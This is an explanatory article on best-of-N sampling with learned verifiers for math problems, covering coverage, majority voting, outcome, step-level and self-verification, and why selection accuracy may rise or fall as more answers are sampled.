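# Imperfect learned verifiers that keep selecting better answers as more are sampled

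## How is one answer chosen from many samples, and why might more samples hurt?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without training it further. The model, called the *generator*, answers the same question N times. A second program, the *verifier*, scores each answer, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Where no exact checker exists, the verifier is usually also a language model, which does not know the true answer and makes mistakes. Much of the research uses mathematics problems because experimenters can check the returned answer against a key afterwards.

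More samples give the generator more chances to be right, and the accuracy of the top-scored answer usually rises at first. With some verifiers, it falls after a few hundred samples. With a few others, researchers have seen no decline in the range of sample sizes they tried.

### Coverage and the majority vote

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Tim cancels a $60 cable package. He buys Netflix for $10 a month, plus a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. How much does he save? The bundle costs $16, so his new total is $26 and he saves $34. In one sampled solution, the model overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered $42.

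Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the generator's solutions reach the right answer of 34, 45% make the $8 mistake and reach 42, and the rest scatter over other values. The chance that at least one of N solutions is right is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 30% for one sample, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Over a whole test set, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the N samples is called *coverage*, or pass@N.

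Coverage grows more slowly when problems differ in difficulty, as they do on real test sets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averages a 27% solve rate on MATH, a set of competition problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, ten tries cover 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Much larger pools of samples do cover most of these problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem from the same model, and coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000.

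Coverage is only the accuracy a system could reach, because it still has to give the user one answer. The simplest way to choose that answer is to return the most frequent final answer, which requires no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this *majority vote* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, calling it self-consistency. They hypothesized that sound solutions, even when they take different routes, agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems that includes Tim's, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

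The hypothesis fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. With the invented shares above, 42 beats 34, and more samples make the wrong result more certain. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the accuracy of the vote settles at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) report an extreme case in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, using a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of 200 solutions by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 124 gave the wrong answer 1, and only one gave the right answer, 601. Voting could not have found the right answer, but a verifier did. It scored the correct solution at 0.98, the best-scored wrong answer at 0.76, and the solutions ending in 1 at 0.36.

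### Three kinds of verifier

An *outcome verifier* is trained on whole solutions, each labeled only by whether its final answer matches the key. A program can produce these labels, but a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is still labeled correct. On Tim's problem, the outcome verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained gave the $42 solution a score of 0.999. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts or scores highly is a *false positive*.

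A *step-level verifier* learns from labels on individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to make it low. If such a verifier gave 0.95 to each of three lines of the $42 solution and 0.1 to the line about the bundle, the solution would score about 0.09.

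A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out a check of a solution before giving a verdict. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. Their verifier recomputed the bundle as $16 and gave the $42 solution a score of 0.0015. When the same model writes and checks the answers, as Gemini did on the AIME problem, the procedure is called *self-verification*.

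Any of these can serve as a ranker, which picks the best of several candidates, or as a gate, which accepts or rejects each candidate by itself. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) draws this distinction. False positives limit how accurate a gate can be. Suppose the gate accepts 90% of right answers to Tim's problem and 20% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 samples are right, 27 right and 14 wrong answers pass. An answer drawn at random from those that pass is right 27 times in 41, or 66%, and further sampling doesn't improve on that. In Iyengar's analysis of this case, the probability of success rises towards this limit and then levels off.

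As the number of samples grows, performance levels off, and it declines only if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues used unit tests to decide which computer programs to accept and applied a penalty for each faulty program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with no penalty for computation, because problems that need many attempts are harder, and false positives are more common on harder problems.

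### What a larger pool adds

Ranking is different because best-of-N always returns the top-scored candidate. It succeeds only when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). Each new sample may be a right answer, but it may also be a wrong answer that scores higher than anything in the pool so far. As N grows, the outcome depends less on how often the verifier errs on typical solutions and more on the upper tail, the highest scores that right and wrong answers reach.

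To measure the two effects separately, one can split accuracy into two factors. *Selection accuracy* is the share of problems on which the returned answer is correct. *Conditional selection accuracy* is the same share counted only on problems where the pool contains a correct answer. Since the verifier cannot return what is not there,

selection accuracy = coverage × conditional selection accuracy.

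Iyengar writes the same product as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it if one exists.

Tim's problem shows how the factors can pull apart. Take a verifier that catches the ordinary $8 mistake, and suppose that right solutions outscore nearly all wrong ones. One sample in 200, though, is an unusually persuasive wrong solution that outscores every right one. The generator is still right 30% of the time. For this one problem, the three quantities are probabilities:

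| Samples (N) | Coverage | Conditional selection accuracy | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Selection accuracy peaks at 12 samples and then falls, even though the verifier has not changed. By that point coverage has almost nothing left to gain, while the chance that the pool contains a persuasive wrong solution keeps growing, from 5% at ten samples to 39% at 100 and 99% at 1,000. Because the verifier's flaw affects only half a percent of samples, it barely shows up in a test on single solutions, but it determines which answer is selected from a pool of a thousand.

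Over a whole test set, a larger N can still raise selection accuracy even when conditional selection accuracy falls. Take 100 problems and suppose that a larger N raises coverage from 60% to 90%, while conditional selection accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Selection accuracy rises from 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% to 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, so the system solves 15 more problems. But it also returns a wrong answer on 18 problems for which it had sampled a correct one, up from 3. At 90% coverage, selection accuracy would end up lower than before only if conditional accuracy dropped below about 63%.

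Conditional accuracy can fall even if the verifier does no worse on any particular problem. The 30 newly covered problems are likely to be hard, with one or two right answers among many wrong ones. If the verifier still succeeds on 95% of the original 60 problems and on half of the 30 new ones, it gets 57 + 15 = 72 right, which is 80% of 90. Conditional accuracy then drops from 95% to 80% only because the new problems are included in the denominator.

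"Keeps rising" can therefore refer to either selection accuracy or conditional selection accuracy. Selection accuracy is what a user cares about, but growing coverage can raise it even while the verifier misses more and more right answers. Conditional selection accuracy removes the direct contribution of coverage. Because coverage never falls as N grows, a rise in conditional selection accuracy guarantees a rise in selection accuracy. The reverse does not hold, as the example with 57% and 72% shows.

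### The decline that OpenAI found in 2021

The standard example of a verifier that gets worse with more samples comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. The dataset has 8,500 problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model as the generator and sampled 100 solutions to every training problem. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone and trained a second 6-billion-parameter model on the labels, making it an outcome verifier in the sense above. When the verifier chose among 100 of the generator's solutions, the two models together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

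The team then varied the number of solutions sampled per problem. Selection accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and declined beyond that. They inferred that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. These solutions are ordinary samples, not deliberate attempts to deceive. The verifier happens to score them too highly, like the persuasive one in 200 in the example above, so choosing the highest-scoring sample tends to select them.

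Another result from Cobbe and colleagues fits this explanation. When they let the top-scored solutions vote on the final answer, the best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. A vote among 30 protects against a single wrong solution that happens to rank first. Still, the explanation is inferred from the shape of a curve, and Cobbe and colleagues qualified the finding with the words "at this scale". The curve is for 6-billion-parameter models, and the verifiers had trained on 100 solutions per problem but had to rank pools many times that size, so the experiment does not show whether a larger verifier or different training would have moved or removed the peak.

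Newer models than those of 2021 show the same pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and ranked them with a publicly available reward model, a verifier trained to score the quality of responses. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the decline to atypical responses, unlike those in the reward model's training data, which earn high scores through superficial features. When they subtracted a penalty for atypicality from each score, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. This supports the explanation more directly than the 2021 curve does, because penalizing atypical responses removed most of the decline.

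With other verifiers, accuracy levels off as more answers are sampled. On MATH, where coverage reached 98.44%, Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest accuracy gain from any of the three was from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 points.

Lightman and colleagues tested a step-level verifier on up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and its lead over the majority vote widened as the pool grew. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own answers in pools of up to 200, and even its conditional selection accuracy improved as the pool grew, which they call *implicit scaling*. Neither verifier was perfect, and larger pools contained more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Why didn't the verifiers select wrong answers more often?

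## What happened when a step-level verifier searched 1,860 solutions per problem?

The experiment began as a comparison between labeling each step of a training solution and labeling only its final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found that the two methods led to about the same accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, many more human labels and the harder MATH problems. They measured each verifier by best-of-N, reasoning that a more reliable verifier will select a correct solution more often.

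### The models and the test

The generator and both verifiers started from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The team first trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make the generator, they sampled solutions to MATH training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them to write one step per line. This fine-tuning was meant to teach the format, not to add skill.

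The team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The team discarded solutions that had not reached an answer within 1,024 tokens, so some problems had fewer than 1,860.

The outcome verifier followed the 2021 method of Cobbe and colleagues with small changes. It was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, labeled by final answer. After every token, it predicted whether the whole solution was correct, and the prediction at the last token was the score. The step-level verifier was trained on about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were wrong ones that an earlier version of the verifier had rated highly. It makes one prediction at the end of each step, all in a single pass over the text.

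### From step probabilities to one score

In one problem that Lightman and colleagues print, 20 students in a class of 30 scored 80 on a test, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100, and the task is to find the class average. The scores add up to 2,520, so the average is 84. The verifier caught a mistake in one of the generator's solutions, which set up the sum correctly but then rewrote it as 80 × 21 + 720 + 100. This turned one of the two 100s into an 80 and gave a total of 2,500 and an average of 83.33.

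The table condenses such solutions to three steps: setting up the sum, working it out and dividing by 30. The probabilities are invented. The last two rows stand for other solutions, in which the verifier rates no step as clearly wrong but rates some as uncertain.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (84) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
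| Wrong (83.33) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| One doubtful step | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Three slightly doubtful steps | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The product comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability that all three steps are right is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right given step 1, times the probability that step 3 is right given both. The step scores roughly fit this pattern because the verifier scores each step after reading everything before it. The training labels also stop at the first mistake, so every labeled step follows steps that the labelers had accepted.

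In the wrong solution, the division by 30 is correct arithmetic on a wrong total and may well get a high score, but the product of the step scores stays low. Their average would be higher, at 0.68. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a starker example of the difference between adding and multiplying. If each step of a 100-step process is right 99% of the time, 99 steps are right on average, but the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

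Multiplying step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias, and they also tried scoring each solution by its weakest step. In the table, the product ranks the solution with one doubtful step above the one with three slightly doubtful steps, and scoring by the weakest step reverses the order. The team also had to decide whether to count neutral labels as right or wrong. Labelers gave these labels to ambiguous steps and to valid steps that made no progress.

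The four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems with the full pools. The product with neutral steps counted as right did best, and the team used it for all their other results. Comparing the rules on the test problems could make the best one look better than it is, but the scores differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems. The product also doesn't seem essential. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a step-level verifier built on Google's PaLM 2-S* scored each solution by its prediction at the last step alone. It still beat an outcome verifier, by a margin that grew with the number of samples.

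### Results on the 500 problems

With 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-level verifier solved 78.2% of the 500 problems, the outcome verifier 72.4% and the majority vote 69.6%. With one solution per problem, all three methods have the same accuracy because there is nothing to choose between. Lightman and colleagues report that the step-level verifier did better across the whole range of pool sizes and that its lead widened as the pools grew.

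All three methods chose from the same pools, so they had the same coverage, and the differences between them come from selection. Rising coverage can still account for part of the widening gap. Suppose one verifier's conditional selection accuracy is always seven points higher than another's. The gap in selection accuracy is then 4.2 points at 60% coverage and 6.3 points at 90%. Lightman and colleagues do not report coverage, so their figures don't show how coverage and conditional selection accuracy each changed. Since coverage cannot exceed 100%, the step-level verifier's conditional selection accuracy with the full pools was at least 78.2%.

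The team also tried combining the verifier with the vote. In a weighted vote, each solution adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. This did not noticeably improve on returning the top-scored solution. Cobbe and colleagues had benefited in 2021 from a vote among top-ranked solutions, which guards against a single wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. The lack of a similar gain in 2023 could mean that such solutions ranked first less often, but this is weak evidence because a weighted vote can also fail when a wrong answer is common. If 500 solutions share a wrong answer and score 0.05 each, they total 25, while two correct solutions scoring 0.9 each total 1.8.

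The 78.2% score is long out of date. The 500 problems became a standard benchmark called MATH-500, and Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists a score of 99.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The experiment is still interesting because it shows how accuracy changed with the number of samples.

### Easy and hard problems

Lightman and colleagues also divided the 500 problems into fifths by how often the generator solved them. The step-level verifier did better than the outcome verifier in every fifth. On the easiest fifth, the outcome verifier's accuracy declined slightly as N grew, which they take as a sign that it scored some wrong solutions too highly. The step-level verifier's accuracy did not decline on the same samples.

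Easy problems are a good test of a verifier because coverage is almost complete from the start. On a problem with the average solve rate for this class, the generator is right 93.5% of the time, so a pool of two has a 99.6% chance of containing a right solution. After that, the main effect of a larger pool is to give the verifier more wrong solutions to reject, from fewer than one on average in a pool of ten to about 121 in a pool of 1,860. If selection accuracy falls on problems like this one, conditional selection accuracy must be falling too.

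More samples helped most on the hardest fifth of problems, many of which have no right solution in a small pool. One problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which equals −√3. The generator solved it 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a pool of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing a right solution, and a pool of 1,860 has about an 84% chance. The actual pool contained one, and the step-level verifier ranked it first, ahead of more than 1,850 wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues say they cherry-picked their examples of success, but they report that the verifier regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time.

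An overall curve combines these effects, so it can rise even if the verifier is getting worse on easy problems. The result on the easiest fifth is therefore better evidence than the overall curve that the step-level verifier could handle a growing number of wrong solutions. But that result covers only 100 problems, and the decline the verifier avoided was slight.

### Results on newer exams

Many MATH problems are discussed online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the test problems in training. Lightman and colleagues removed the matches they could find from their mathematical text, but they could not rule out rephrased copies. They argued that any leak would help all the methods about equally. They also tested both verifiers on exams released after the base model's training data had been compiled. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college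 credit, and two levels of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each method chose from 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Step-level verifier | Outcome verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
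| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The step-level verifier came first on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its human labels covered only mathematics. The outcome verifier did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions. So the step-level verifier's advantage does not depend on leaked test problems. These exams used 100 solutions per problem, fewer than the number at which the 2021 verifier's results began to decline, so it is unknown whether the step-level verifier would have kept improving with more solutions. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that it did not know how broadly the results would apply outside mathematics.

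### Mistakes that fooled the verifier

The step-level verifier failed on 109 of the 500 problems. In each case, either the pool contained no right solution or a wrong solution outscored every right one. Lightman and colleagues do not say how many failures were of each kind, but they print four wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

In one of these problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's. Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? The contents match only if Bob returns a ball of the color he received. Two of the six balls in his bag at that point have that color, so the probability is 1/3.

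The generator's solution correctly counted 30 possible outcomes, since Alice can choose any of five balls and Bob any of six. It then counted only five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one for each color. There are ten, because for each color Bob can return either his own ball or the one Alice gave him. The solution divided 5 by 30 and answered 1/6.

Only the count of five is wrong, and the later lines follow from it. The sentence giving that count contains no calculation to check, and a reader has to picture Bob's bag after the first move to see the error. The generator solved this problem 18.5% of the time, so a full pool of 1,860 solutions would contain about 344 correct ones, and the difficulty was not a shortage of correct solutions.

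Two of the other errors are also miscounts. One solution had to find how many digits repeat in the decimal form of 31/11111. The repeating block is 00279, but the solution dropped the leading zeros and answered 3 instead of 5. Another correctly wrote out 14 terms of a sequence in which the 11th term equals the first, but then claimed that the sequence repeats every 12 terms. In the fourth error, the solution subtracted 12x from only one side of an equation. The generator solved these three problems between 9.1% and 17.6% of the time, so wrong solutions far outnumbered right ones in their pools.

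### Why labels on steps might help

Lightman and colleagues attribute the step-level verifier's success to easier *credit assignment*, the task of working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. Both verifiers get the same information from a correct solution, that every step is right. For a wrong solution, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while the step labels also show where the first one is.

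The difference matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution is wrong and one more "wrong" label adds little. Roughly, if 95% of solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong gives about 0.07 bits of information, while learning which of 16 equally likely steps contains the first mistake gives 4 bits.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental this advantage is. In Emadi's model, the information a final result carries about an earlier step shrinks by a constant factor with every step in between. If the factor is 0.85, about 20% of the information is left after ten steps and less than 1% after thirty. Beyond a certain distance, the number of labeled solutions needed to judge an early step grows exponentially. Whether a MATH solution of 15 or 20 steps is long enough for this to matter depends on the factor and the amount of training data.

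Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study data with only a total reward for each solution, and they fit a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the observed totals. They prove that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms, not from missing information.

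Polynomial factors can still be large. To keep the error in their bound fixed, the number of training solutions must grow with the cube of the number of steps, which is a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps. The theorem also requires coverage, which here has a different meaning than before. The training data must include enough examples of the kinds of steps on which the learned rewards will later be used. Emadi argues that long reasoning chains violate this condition because the mismatch grows exponentially with length. Best-of-N can increase the mismatch further, since choosing the top solution out of N can make a rare solution up to N times as likely to be returned as it was to be sampled in one draw. The error bound grows with the square root of such ratios.

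Neither theory directly addresses the highest-scoring solutions in a large pool. Easier credit assignment would explain why the step-level verifier makes fewer mistakes, but its performance could still decline at a larger N. Perhaps the outcome verifier had learned to reward features that often accompany right answers, such as a confident style or a familiar method, and large pools contain wrong solutions with all of those features. A verifier trained to locate errors would rely less on them. Lightman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

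### What the comparison leaves open

The two verifiers differed in more than how detailed their labels were. People judged the reasoning for the step-level verifier, while the outcome verifier's labels were assigned automatically, without checking it. Only about 14% of the solutions with step labels ended in the right answer, because the team had looked for persuasive wrong ones. The outcome verifier was trained on a random sample more than ten times as large.

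Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets are not directly comparable, and they ran further experiments on smaller models to separate the causes. They also trained the large outcome verifier on the step-labeled solutions mixed with random ones, but it did not improve. So training on the persuasive wrong solutions was not enough by itself, at least when they were mixed with random ones and labeled only by outcome.

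A comparison with the 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues is even harder. The 2023 outcome verifier was trained in nearly the same way, but with a larger base model and harder problems, and Lightman and colleagues describe only a slight decline, on the easiest fifth of the problems. The larger model may have made the verifier less likely to rate wrong solutions highly. But the harder problems could also have kept the overall curve from falling, because new correct solutions to MATH problems keep appearing long after 400 samples, and these gains can hide losses on the easy problems.

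## Why does a model select better from its own answers when it samples more of them?

Lightman and colleagues trained their step-level verifier on about 800,000 human labels. Without training a verifier, Zhao and colleagues at Google Research prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024, to answer each question 200 times and then check its own answers. They also measured conditional selection accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues did not report.

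### The procedure

After sampling 200 answers, the model checks each one 50 separate times. Each check is a conversation of several turns. First, the model rewrites the answer as a theorem stating the final result, a list of lemmas (smaller claims the theorem depends on), and a proof of each. At this stage, the prompts tell it to assume the answer is right and to spell out every step.

Then the model goes through the rewritten proof sentence by sentence and lists the claims that look suspicious. For each one, it considers whether the final answer depends on the claim and tries to prove it. If it can't prove the claim, it tries to prove a corrected version. If the correction changes the final answer or breaks the argument, the model reports a fatal error. Otherwise the answer passes.

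Each answer gets 50 checks, and its score is the share it passes. The procedure selects the answer with the highest score. When the top scores are close, the full procedure also compares candidates directly, but Zhao and colleagues left that step out of their experiments on pool size.

### What repeated verdicts can correct

If the model accepts an answer with probability p on each check, the average of n independent verdicts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an answer that the model accepts half the time, the standard error is 0.5 with one verdict and about 0.07 with 50.

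The extra precision matters most in a large pool. Suppose one right answer passes 80% of its checks and 199 wrong answers each pass 30% of theirs. With one check per answer, about 60 wrong answers pass, and a random choice among the passing answers returns the right one about 1% of the time. With 50 checks per answer, the best-scoring wrong answer typically passes about 48%, well below the 80% expected for the right one. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that gains were largest when they increased both the number of answers and the number of checks.

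Averaging verdicts does not help when the model consistently prefers a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer passes 60% of its checks and a wrong one passes 80%. With one verdict each and ties broken at random, the right answer wins 40% of the time. With 50 verdicts each, it wins about 1% of the time.

Other experiments show this limit. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), going from one verdict to 16 raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with smaller gains as the number grew. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a generative verifier and took majority votes over its verdicts. On solutions to 2024 AIME problems, the vote was right about 94.5% of the time with two verdicts per solution and 97.5% with 64. They attribute the remaining mistakes to bias in the model, which more verdicts cannot remove.

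Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured noise and bias separately in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. For a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, let p now be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. They split this error into p², the squared bias, and p(1 − p), the variance. If the wrong answer outranks the right one every time, p is 1 and the error is all bias.

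Two models repeatedly scored their own answers in groups of four. Between the 10th and 20th rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66% to 87% of the error.

One example shows how stable a misjudgment can be. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. The correct answer is 1/576, but a wrong solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and got 576. When the model checked this solution by itself, it gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts.

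How much repetition helps therefore depends on whether the verdicts are wrong on different items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one test set. At a correlation of 0.95, a model that errs on 30% of items will repeat a mistake on a second try more than 96% of the time.

### Results against the majority vote

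Zhao and colleagues tested the full procedure on 15 AIME problems from 2024, the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used, and mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of training data. The table gives results, including coverage, as numbers of questions, and the last column shows the results for self-verification.

| Benchmark | Questions | One answer | Majority vote | Self-verification | Coverage | Conditional selection accuracy |
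|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 | 94% |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 | 82% |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 | 71% |

Self-verification beat the vote on all four benchmarks, though the AIME result rests on very few problems. Even with more samples, at 1,000 answers per question, the vote still solved fewer problems: 3 on AIME, 460 on MATH, 120 on LiveBench Math and 73 on LiveBench Reasoning.

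Coverage on LiveBench Reasoning partly reflects lucky guesses. In its Web of Lies puzzles, the answer is three words, each "yes" or "no", which allows only eight possible answers. 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A right answer in the pool may therefore come with reasoning that a careful verifier should reject, which makes 71% a harsh measure of the verifier.

The vote did better than self-verification on one of the six LiveBench subtasks, the Olympiad questions, solving 11 of the 44 (25.0%) compared with 10 (22.7%). Each question gives a proof with its formulas removed, and the model has to match each gap to a formula from a numbered list, so the answer is a sequence of numbers that might begin 19, 32, 20. Zhao and colleagues explain that their prompts don't suit this format, because such a sequence can't sensibly be restated as a theorem. At least one of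 the 200 sampled answers was right on 20 of the questions, but self-verification selected a right answer on only 10.

### One right answer among 200

The AIME problem on which one answer in 200 was right asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy

a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

Together, the two conditions reduce to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers must be 100. If a is 100, b can be any integer from 0 to 200, which gives 201 triples. The same holds for b and c, making 603. This counts (100, 100, 100) three times instead of once, so the answer is 601.

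A solver who finds only (100, 100, 100) gets 1, the most common answer. A verifier can refute that answer by finding one more triple, such as (0, 100, 200), without solving the whole problem. This fits the low scores of the solutions with that answer, which are at most 0.36. With 50 verdicts per solution, the standard error is about 0.02 for the right solution's score of 0.98 and about 0.06 for the highest-scoring wrong solution's 0.76. The gap between the two scores is too large to be only noise.

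A larger pool helps in this example because it is more likely to contain the right answer, 601. The verifier would presumably choose 601 from any pool that contained it, so its selection doesn't improve with pool size. A random half of the 200 answers would contain 601 half the time. If the model's true solve rate is one in 200, a fresh set of 200 answers would contain no right answer about 37% of the time.

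When Shi and Jin sampled 256 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems from 2025, four problems had exactly one right solution. Their trained verifier found it on only one of them. The other three involved spatial reasoning, at which their base model was weak.

### Implicit scaling

Zhao and colleagues call a question *ambiguous* if at least one of the sampled answers is right. Accuracy on these questions is therefore conditional selection accuracy. It rose as they sampled more answers and kept the number of verdicts per answer fixed, though they had expected it to fall.

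Their explanation is that right answers differ in quality. One may reach the correct result but skip a difficult step or make a mistake that doesn't affect the result, while another is complete and easy to follow. A larger pool is more likely to contain a complete, clear right answer, and best-of-N needs only one. They named the effect implicit scaling because sampling more answers improves selection without changing the verifier.

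In a plain-language summary, Zhao and colleagues wrote that self-verification "becomes easier" as the pool of answers grows, which is true of selecting an answer but not of checking each one. In the experiments on pool size, the model saw one candidate at a time, so its verdict on an answer could not depend on how many others there were.

An invented example shows how the effect could work. Suppose 2% of samples are correct and well written and score 0.9, while another 8% are correct but hard to follow and score 0.5. A common wrong solution makes up 30% of samples and scores 0.7, and the remaining samples are wrong and score 0.2. The third column of the table gives conditional selection accuracy for this case. The last column adds a very persuasive wrong solution that scores 0.95 and makes up one sample in 5,000.

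| Samples (N) | Coverage | Without the persuasive wrong solution | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14% |

In a pool of ten samples, the right solutions are usually hard to follow, and the common wrong solution outscores them. A pool of 200 almost always contains a well-written right solution. The third column thus matches Zhao and colleagues' explanation.

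However, larger pools also contain better-written wrong answers. Accuracy in the last column rises up to 200 samples, much as it does in the third, but later collapses. Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 answers per question, so their results are consistent with both cases.

### Could the rise have another cause?

Coverage grows with N, so conditional selection accuracy is measured on a different set of questions at 200 samples than at 10. The newly covered questions are often hard and lower the average, as results from Shi and Jin's trained verifier illustrate. Their selection rule combines the verdicts on all solutions with the same final answer. With small pools, its accuracy was close to coverage. With 256 solutions, it solved 25 of the 28 problems that had a right solution in the pool, or 89%. All three failed problems had only one right solution, so the growing set of questions can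 account for the decline.

The average can also rise for the same reason, if the new questions are hard to solve but easy to check, like the one about triples. In an invented example with two questions, the generator is right 40% of the time on the first, but the verifier picks a right answer in only 20% of the pools that contain one, whatever their size. On the second, the generator is right 3% of the time and the verifier always recognizes a right answer. Across both questions, conditional selection accuracy is 37% at 10 samples, 55% at 50 and 60% at 200. It rises because the second question counts for more as its coverage grows, while selection on each question stays the same.

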